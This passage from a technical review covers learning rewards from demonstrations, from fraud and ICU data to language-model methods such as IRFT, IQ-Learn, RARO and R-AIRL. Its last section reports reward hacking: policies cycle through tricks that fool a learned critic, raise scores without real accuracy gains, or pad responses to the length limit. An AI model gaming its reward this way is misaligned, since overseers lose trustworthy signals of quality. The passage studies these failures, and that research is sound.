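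The researchers also checked whether the reward was plausible. In one fraudulent sequence, it highlighted rapid attempts to charge the same amount to several cards, followed by attempts at a lower amount. A rule based on this pattern matched 3.95% of fraudulent sequences in the validation data and 0.25% of legitimate ones. The pattern therefore helps find fraud, but it may not reflect a preference.

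A fraudster may lower the amount because of a mistaken belief about the platform. If they think a $50 payment has an 80% chance of going through and a $100 payment only 20%, the smaller payment has the higher expected value to them, $40 against $20. If both actually have a 50% chance, the larger payment is worth twice as much, and an analyst who used the real chances would infer a preference for small payments. Whether the cause is a belief or a preference hardly matters for finding suspicious sequences, but it does matter for predicting how fraudsters would respond to new rules, because they can discover that their beliefs were wrong.

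### Comparing a learned reward with dopamine

Wu and colleagues compared the rewards they learned with dopamine levels in part of the brain. They analysed 159 recordings of mice exploring an arena without any explicit reward. An earlier study had used a depth camera to divide the movement into short units called syllables, such as grooming and sniffing, and had recorded dopamine at the same time. Wu and colleagues treated the current syllable as the state and the next one as the action, giving ten states and ten actions. They learned a distribution of rewards for each state-action pair and found a correlation of around 0.3 between its mean and the mean dopamine level.

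A correlation of 0.3 corresponds to about 9% of the variance, which is modest but could still be interesting in data this noisy. It is hard to interpret because log π(a|s) is always among the rewards that fit. Choosing an action here is the same as choosing the next state, so log π(a|s) is the logarithm of how often mice make each transition. A natural baseline would therefore be the correlation between dopamine and these log frequencies. The published comparison is with other reward-learning methods, so it does not show how much inferring a reward adds beyond counting transitions.

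A further complication is that many neuroscientists think dopamine signals a prediction error, r + γV(s′) − V(s), which measures how much better things turned out than expected. In the maximum-entropy model of these mice, that quantity equals log π(a|s), so if they are right, dopamine should follow the transition frequencies rather than the reward. Wu and colleagues cite an earlier finding that a simulated agent with dopamine as its reward reproduced the observed transitions. This doesn't show whether dopamine signals reward or prediction error, because an agent rewarded with log π(a|s) would reproduce them too.

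They also report that a skewed reward distribution matched the shape of the dopamine signal better than the Bayesian alternatives did. But they chose a skewed form partly because earlier research had found that dopamine signals are skewed, so they did not arrive at it from behaviour alone.

Ten syllables are also a coarse description of a mouse's behaviour. Suppose a mouse always runs after sniffing and then grooming, and always rears up after running and then grooming. If both histories are equally common, the log shows running and rearing equally often after grooming. The model would treat this as indifference, although the mouse's behaviour is completely predictable. Adding the previous syllable to the state would fix this case, but it would also spread the same data over ten times as many states.

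### Unrecorded aims in intensive care

A medical log may leave out what the physicians were trying to achieve. Guidelines for septic shock recommend vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure. *Unmasking Toxic Mimicry in Medical Offline Reinforcement Learning for ICU Sepsis Management* (2026) reports that physicians often stop these drugs because the patient has moved to comfort care, not because the patient has improved, and that the records have no label to distinguish the two. In studies it cites, the share of patients dying in intensive care who had life-sustaining treatment withdrawn ranges from 0% to 84%.

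The paper concerns reinforcement learning, but the consequences may be worse when the reward is inferred from the physicians' choices. Suppose physicians continue vasopressors 95% of the time when the aim is survival and 5% of the time when it is comfort, and that sicker patients are more likely to be in comfort care.

| Patients | Share in comfort care | Vasopressors continued | Inferred advantage of continuing |
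|---|---|---|---|
| Moderately ill | 5% | 90.5% | 2.25 |
| Most severely ill | 60% | 41% | −0.36 |

The last column is the difference in Q between continuing and stopping, which should be 2.94 in both rows for patients whose aim is survival. Without the missing label, a model would infer that physicians prefer to stop treating the sickest patients. A policy trained on that reward could withdraw treatment from people who wanted it while still predicting the average held-out decision correctly.

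Written clinical notes might include aims of care that the structured records omit, so they could help where more structured records wouldn't. *Learning Preference-Based Objectives from Clinical Narratives for Dynamic Sepsis Treatment* (2026) draws on clinical text for its objectives, and notes that rewards can be learned from comparisons between patients' trajectories as well as from demonstrations.

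Missing variables can also distort the estimated dynamics. Shao (2025), in *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees*, gives the example of airline tickets. Prices and sales both rise during holidays, so a model that omits holidays may attribute the higher sales to the higher prices. An inverse method using that model might then interpret managers' failure to raise prices in ordinary weeks as an aversion to revenue.

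One remedy is an instrumental variable, something that changes the action but affects the outcome only through it. In Shao's example, fuel costs raise ticket prices without changing how many people want to fly, so they can be used to estimate the effect of price on sales. For imitation, Shao also develops methods that use the history of a trajectory to recover part of what the expert knew. These methods learn policies. They could improve the estimated dynamics in a reward-learning method, but they would not identify the expert's reward.

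### Students with different aims

A learner can try to infer which experts share an aim without using labels. Islam (2026), in *Offline Apprenticeship Learning for Human-Centric Environments*, does this with students using a computer tutor for probability. The students decide how to work on each problem, for example by studying a worked solution or solving it themselves. The method, EM-EDM, alternates between assigning demonstrations to clusters, based on how well each cluster's policy explains them, and refitting each policy to its cluster. Using 53 demonstrations, it predicted students' decisions better than the other apprenticeship methods and two policies from deep reinforcement learning.

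A demonstrator's aims can also change partway through a demonstration. A second method, THEMES, divides each trajectory into segments and learns a policy for each type of segment. Islam reports that it beat the alternatives on one educational dataset and three clinical ones. In another experiment, adding worse demonstrations lowered performance unless the method also ranked them by quality. The ranked method kept its advantage when tested across semesters. Because the students differ each semester, this is a mild test of predicting behaviour after a real change.

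Better predictions don't prove that the clusters correspond to different aims. In the intensive-care example, a method with two clusters could separate cases where physicians nearly always continue vasopressors from those where they nearly always stop them. The same clusters would appear if every physician had the same aim but some patients had a condition, missing from the records, that made the drugs useless. An analyst could check a sample of charts to find out which explanation is right.

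Islam also tested a learned policy, StuEDM, in a classroom. It lets students make their own decisions and intervenes only when a student's choice differs from the policy's. Students using it had higher test scores and larger learning gains than a group whose problems were presented in the same formats but without adaptive guidance. After adjustment for scores on an earlier test, they also did better than students guided by a conservative Q-learning policy, which was trained on a much larger set of records. The comparisons used one-sided tests, and the comparison with the unguided group used an augmented sample of that group.

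The trial supports the claim that a policy learned offline from a small log can help students. It provides less evidence about whether the method identified what the demonstrators valued. StuEDM overrode students less than half as often as the Q-learning policy did, so some of its advantage may have come from intervening less. Adding a group in which the tutor overrode students as often as StuEDM did, but at random, would help test this.

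## Language models and written demonstrations

In the hospital and classroom studies, the outcome of an action depended partly on things missing from the records, but when a language model generates text, the state that follows each action is known exactly. The model produces a response one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. *From $r$ to $Q^*$* (2024) describes this as a decision process in which the state is the prompt plus the tokens written so far, the action is the next token, and the next state adds that token to the end of the current one. *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation* (2026) uses an undiscounted version in which a special token ends the response and nothing after it earns a reward.

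For language models, the expert log is a set of prompts with responses written by people or stronger models. The next state is just the existing text with the model's output appended, so the learner has no environment model to estimate and no double-sampling problem. It can also generate its own responses to any prompt, which lets it compute the term of the likelihood gradient that depends on which states the current policy visits. These advantages hold only for single responses, because in a conversation another person writes part of the next state and the learner has to predict it.

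Even when the learner knows the dynamics, it doesn't know how the expert would judge the responses it generates. It also can't estimate the expert's policy by counting how often the expert takes each action in a given state, because long texts almost never repeat, so most states in the log appear only once, with one action.

### What a response's total reward can reveal

Without discounting, the inversion formula for a single token becomes

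r(s,a) = log π(a|s) + V(s) − V(s′)

Adding this up over a response y to a prompt x, each intermediate value appears once with a plus and once with a minus. The value after the end of the response is zero, which leaves

R(x,y) = log π(y|x) + V(x)

The total reward of a response is therefore its log-probability under the expert plus a constant V(x) that depends only on the prompt x. If the expert is twice as likely to write one response as another to the same prompt, the more likely response has a reward higher by log 2, or about 0.69. Rewards can't be compared across prompts, because the expert data don't determine V(x).

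The split of reward among tokens is arbitrary. Suppose a writer asked to name a colour begins with "dark" half the time, and follows it with "blue" 40% of the time. The log-probability of "dark blue" is −1.61. One reward function that fits gives −0.69 to "dark" and −0.92 to "blue", and another gives 0 to "dark" and −1.61 to "blue", with matching changes to the other colours. It's impossible to tell from the log which word the writer cared about. *Direct Value Optimization* (2025) points out that grouping tokens into larger steps doesn't change the total either.

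This ambiguity is less harmful here than for robots, since concatenation works the same way in every new task. It still matters when someone scores an unfinished response or averages the reward over tokens instead of summing it. Suppose a 20-token response has a log-probability of −20 and a 40-token response to the same prompt has −30. If V(x) is 0, their average rewards per token are −1 and −0.75, so the longer response scores higher, but if V(x) is 100, the averages are 4 and 1.75, and the shorter one does.

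Most language-model research replaces the entropy bonus with a penalty, weighted by β, for moving away from a reference model, usually the model before training. The total reward is then β times the log of the ratio of the trained model's probability for the response to the reference model's, plus a constant that depends only on the prompt. If the whole reward arrives at the end of the response, β times each token's log-ratio equals the change in soft value from one token to the next. *TreeBoN* (2024) uses this result to judge partly written responses.

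### Why supervised fine-tuning is hard to beat

Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to make each token of the demonstrations more probable, which is behaviour cloning applied to text. Inverse reinforcement learning leads to the same policy when it maximises the likelihood of the demonstrations over unrestricted rewards, so any gain over fine-tuning has to come from a restriction on the reward or some other change to the method.

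One possible source of the difference from fine-tuning is a limit on the reward. *Getting More Juice Out of the SFT Data* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with one prompt and three possible responses, which the reference model considers equally likely. The log contains only the third response. Fine-tuning eventually gives that response a probability of 1. If rewards must lie between 0 and R, the best-fitting reward gives it a probability of e^(R/β)/(2 + e^(R/β)), which is 91% when R/β is 3. The difference comes entirely from the limit and shrinks to zero as R grows.

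Their main algorithm, IRFT, learns the reward implicitly. Its gradient raises the log-probability of the demonstrated response and lowers that of a response the model has generated. If the generated response comes from the current model, the second part averages to zero, leaving only the fine-tuning gradient. Suppose the model writes A with probability 0.8 and B with probability 0.2. As the probability of A increases, log π(A) rises at a rate of 1/0.8 and log π(B) falls at a rate of 1/0.2. Weighting these rates by 0.8 and 0.2 gives an average of 1 − 1 = 0.

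In practice, IRFT differs from fine-tuning because it passes the difference through a logistic loss and reuses responses generated at the start of each round. Li and colleagues applied it to Zephyr, a 7-billion-parameter model that had already undergone supervised fine-tuning, using 50,000 examples from a dialogue dataset. The best of four new schedules raised the average score on six benchmarks from 59.48 to 61.03, while the other three scored between 59.85 and 60.71. SPIN, an earlier method that is a special case of IRFT, reached 61.02. On a 1.4-billion-parameter model, the best IRFT score was 37.69, against 37.27 for fine-tuning. Contrasting demonstrations with the model's own text may help a little, but these results give no reason to prefer IRFT to SPIN.

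### IQ-Learn on text

Wulfmeier, Bloesch and colleagues (2024), in *Imitating Language via Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, rewrote the IQ-Learn objective so that its relation to fine-tuning is explicit. For each logged token, the loss is

−log π(a|s) + λ ( log π(a|s) + V(s) − γV(s′) )²

The expression in brackets is the reward from the inversion formula, so the second term penalises large rewards. With λ = 0, only fine-tuning remains.

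The penalty presumably works only because real networks have to treat similar texts alike. Suppose each prompt has one logged response, so each state has one logged action. A network that could set V freely in each state could then make every logged reward zero without changing any token's probability, and the penalty would do nothing.

That effect helped in the experiments, which used T5 models with 250 million to 3 billion parameters and a small PaLM 2 model. On English-to-German translation, training on the log alone (λ = 0) gave a test BLEU score of 32.3, which measures overlap with reference translations. All seven positive values of λ tested gave scores between 33.7 and 35.7. On maths and summarisation the gains were smaller, and the T5 models' responses also became more varied.

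Regularisation seems the best explanation for IQ-Learn's gains over fine-tuning. On small subsets of a news-summary dataset, fine-tuning overfitted and its scores fell as training continued, while IQ-Learn's did not. Wulfmeier and colleagues also found larger gains on tasks with longer responses, which fits the older argument about compounding errors.

Training a T5 model on its own text made its responses to maths problems more varied but hardly improved accuracy, though it should have helped if compounding errors were the main problem. Wulfmeier and colleagues suggest that the model can't return to an earlier state after writing a wrong token, so it has little to learn about recovering. In a toy problem where the agent could undo mistakes, adding its own experience raised the success rate by over 11%. When it couldn't undo them, the difference was much smaller and within the margin of error.

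In a version trained partly on the model's own text, the rank correlation between a response's total recovered reward and its quality score was 0.64 for one summarisation measure, 0.43 for translation and 0.17 for maths. For plain fine-tuning, the correlations were close to zero.

The comparison is less informative than it looks because the correlations pool responses to different prompts, and each total includes V(x). Fine-tuning leaves V(x) arbitrary, which could hide any information about quality in the log-probabilities. IQ-Learn influences V(x), so its reward might partly reflect which prompts are easy. Comparing several responses to the same prompt would avoid both problems.

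### Demonstrations of reasoning

Demonstrations often leave out the reasoning behind an answer. A model that reasons before answering could reach the same answer through a huge number of different lines of reasoning, and the likelihood of the answer is a sum over all of them. Fine-tuning on the answer alone bypasses the reasoning. Reward learning can therefore add something that the earlier experiments didn't test.

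In *Escaping the Verifier*, Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov (2025) introduced RARO, a method that trains one model in two roles. The policy reasons and then answers a question. The critic compares that answer with an expert's and either picks one as the expert's or declares a tie. The policy receives a reward when the critic picks its answer, and a smaller one for a tie. RARO updates both roles throughout training.

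They tested it on Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters. The Countdown task is to combine four numbers to make 24. DeepMath is a collection of general maths problems, and they kept only the final answers as demonstrations. For poetry, they used GPT-5 to judge whether each poem was better than the published poet's original.

| Task and model size | Before training | Fine-tuning | RARO | Training with an answer checker |
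|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown, 1.5 billion | 2.0% | 40.7% | 54.4% | 57.7% |
| DeepMath, 7 billion | 44.2% | 42.3% | 57.5% | 66.2% |
| Poetry, 7 billion | 1.2% | 5.9% | 25.0% | – |

RARO's advantage over fine-tuning on Countdown depends on how many tokens the model can use to reason. Fine-tuning scored 40.7% at every limit, while RARO scored 33.1% with 256 tokens, matched fine-tuning with 512, and reached 61.3% with 4,096. So the finding of Wulfmeier and colleagues that a model's own text adds little accuracy doesn't apply to models that learn to reason. Such a model can't delete what it has written, but it can recover from a mistake by writing "too high" and trying another combination.

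These results don't extend to every method that contrasts demonstrations with the model's own responses. Cai and colleagues also tried three rounds of direct preference optimisation, treating the expert's answer as preferred to the model's, which is close to what SPIN and IRFT do. On DeepMath with the largest model, the best round scored 36.9%, lower than the model's score before training.

It is also unclear how much of RARO's success on DeepMath comes from a learned reward. The demonstrations are the correct final answers, and the critic receives the correct answer alongside the policy's, so it can do much of its task by checking whether the two match. When the critic judged answers one at a time, the smallest model scored 36.9%, compared with 41.3% for the full method and 35.7% for fine-tuning. Countdown and poetry are better tests because many different answers can be good.

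The trained critic is useful even without the expert's answer. Cai and colleagues had the largest model write 16 answers to each DeepMath problem and used the critic to choose among them in a knockout tournament. Accuracy rose from 57.8% to 68.4%.

#### Scoring the steps

*Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Fanconi, Astorga and van der Schaar, 2025) uses demonstrations that include the reasoning. Its method, R-AIRL, adapts adversarial inverse reinforcement learning. A critic learns to separate good reasoning from bad, and the policy trains on the critic's scores. The paper compares a single score at the end of a response with scores every 15 tokens and at every token.

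With a single score at the end, R-AIRL beat fine-tuning in seven of nine combinations of model and dataset. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, the gains were 14 to 16 percentage points. On the medical and general-knowledge questions, the differences ranged from −3.9 to +1.7 points, with margins of error around 2. The main comparison doesn't include the models' scores before training, so part of the GSM8K gap may come from fine-tuning making them worse, as it did on DeepMath.

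Fanconi and colleagues train the critic to do more than tell the expert's text from the model's. They label a generated response as good if its final answer matches the expert's, and they add expert solutions with deliberate errors as bad examples. In a test on GSM8K with a smaller model, labeling responses by their final answers raised accuracy from 31% to 56%. Adding the solutions with deliberate errors then changed accuracy by at most 2 points, but made the reward better at ranking responses.

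Most of the training signal therefore seems to come from grading answers. If the expert's answers are correct, a learner could grade its own answers by matching them to the expert's, without a critic. Fanconi and colleagues report that a reward for correct answers beat R-AIRL in all nine combinations. A learned reward is more valuable where answers can't be matched, but these datasets don't test that.

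They also tested whether the reward can locate a mistake by changing one number or operator in a correct GSM8K solution and finding where the reward dropped most. For the best model, with scores at every token, the largest drop was within one token of the error 65.8% of the time, about 54 points above chance. Demonstrations alone could not have produced this result, since they leave the split of reward among tokens arbitrary. The information came from the solutions with deliberate errors, which included the same kinds of changes as the test.

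### Exploiting the learned reward

During training, a language model can generate text unlike the demonstrations, where a reward learned from them may be wrong. This is another case of reward extrapolation error, made worse by the large number of possible responses. A critic that keeps training can correct these errors, but only after the policy has started to exploit them.

Cai and colleagues saw this happen when they did not train the critic on a store of past answers. The policy cycled through tricks that had worked before and that the critic no longer detected. Training eventually collapsed, and accuracy fell to 35.4%, about the same as with fine-tuning. With the store, training was stable on both maths tasks, but the rewards still oscillated on poetry. They also report that the critic may prefer very different answers at different points in training, which makes it hard to regard any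 one version of it as the expert's reward.

Fanconi and colleagues found cases where the learned reward rose without any lasting improvement in accuracy. Having the critic score the output more frequently made this more common. On GSM8K, one model reached 38.4% accuracy when the critic scored every token and 85.8% when it scored only the end.

A model can also exploit a reward through the length of its responses, because a constant added to every token's reward favours longer responses, just as it favoured staying upright on Hopper. When Wulfmeier and colleagues trained a summarisation model with GAIL, the adversarial imitation method, using only positive rewards, it often wrote until it hit the length limit, and the summaries got worse. They point out that negative rewards can instead teach a model to stop immediately. Adding ordinary fine-tuning to the objective helped.

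Learned rewards have worked well for choosing among a few responses. Fanconi and colleagues generated 16 responses per question and kept the one with the highest average reward. This beat a random choice in 26 of 27 settings, by up to 17.4 points, although the largest gain was for the model that had dropped to 38.4%. Rewards learned on one dataset also helped to choose responses on the others. With more samples, however, a simple majority vote did about as well, and weighting the votes by reward gave the best results.

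Choosing from 16 responses is a mild test, because training can search far more responses and make the policy produce more of whatever scores highest.

Training a model on a frozen reward is a harder test, and Li and colleagues did this with their other algorithm, RFT. They trained a reward on 10,000 demonstrated responses, froze it, and then used it to train a 1.4-billion-parameter model. The model's responses scored higher on average than those of a model fine-tuned on the same data. But the scores came from a separate reward model that had also been used to select the 10,000 demonstrations for their high scores. The learned reward could have picked up the scoring model's quirks from those demonstrations, which would have raised the test scores without making the responses better.
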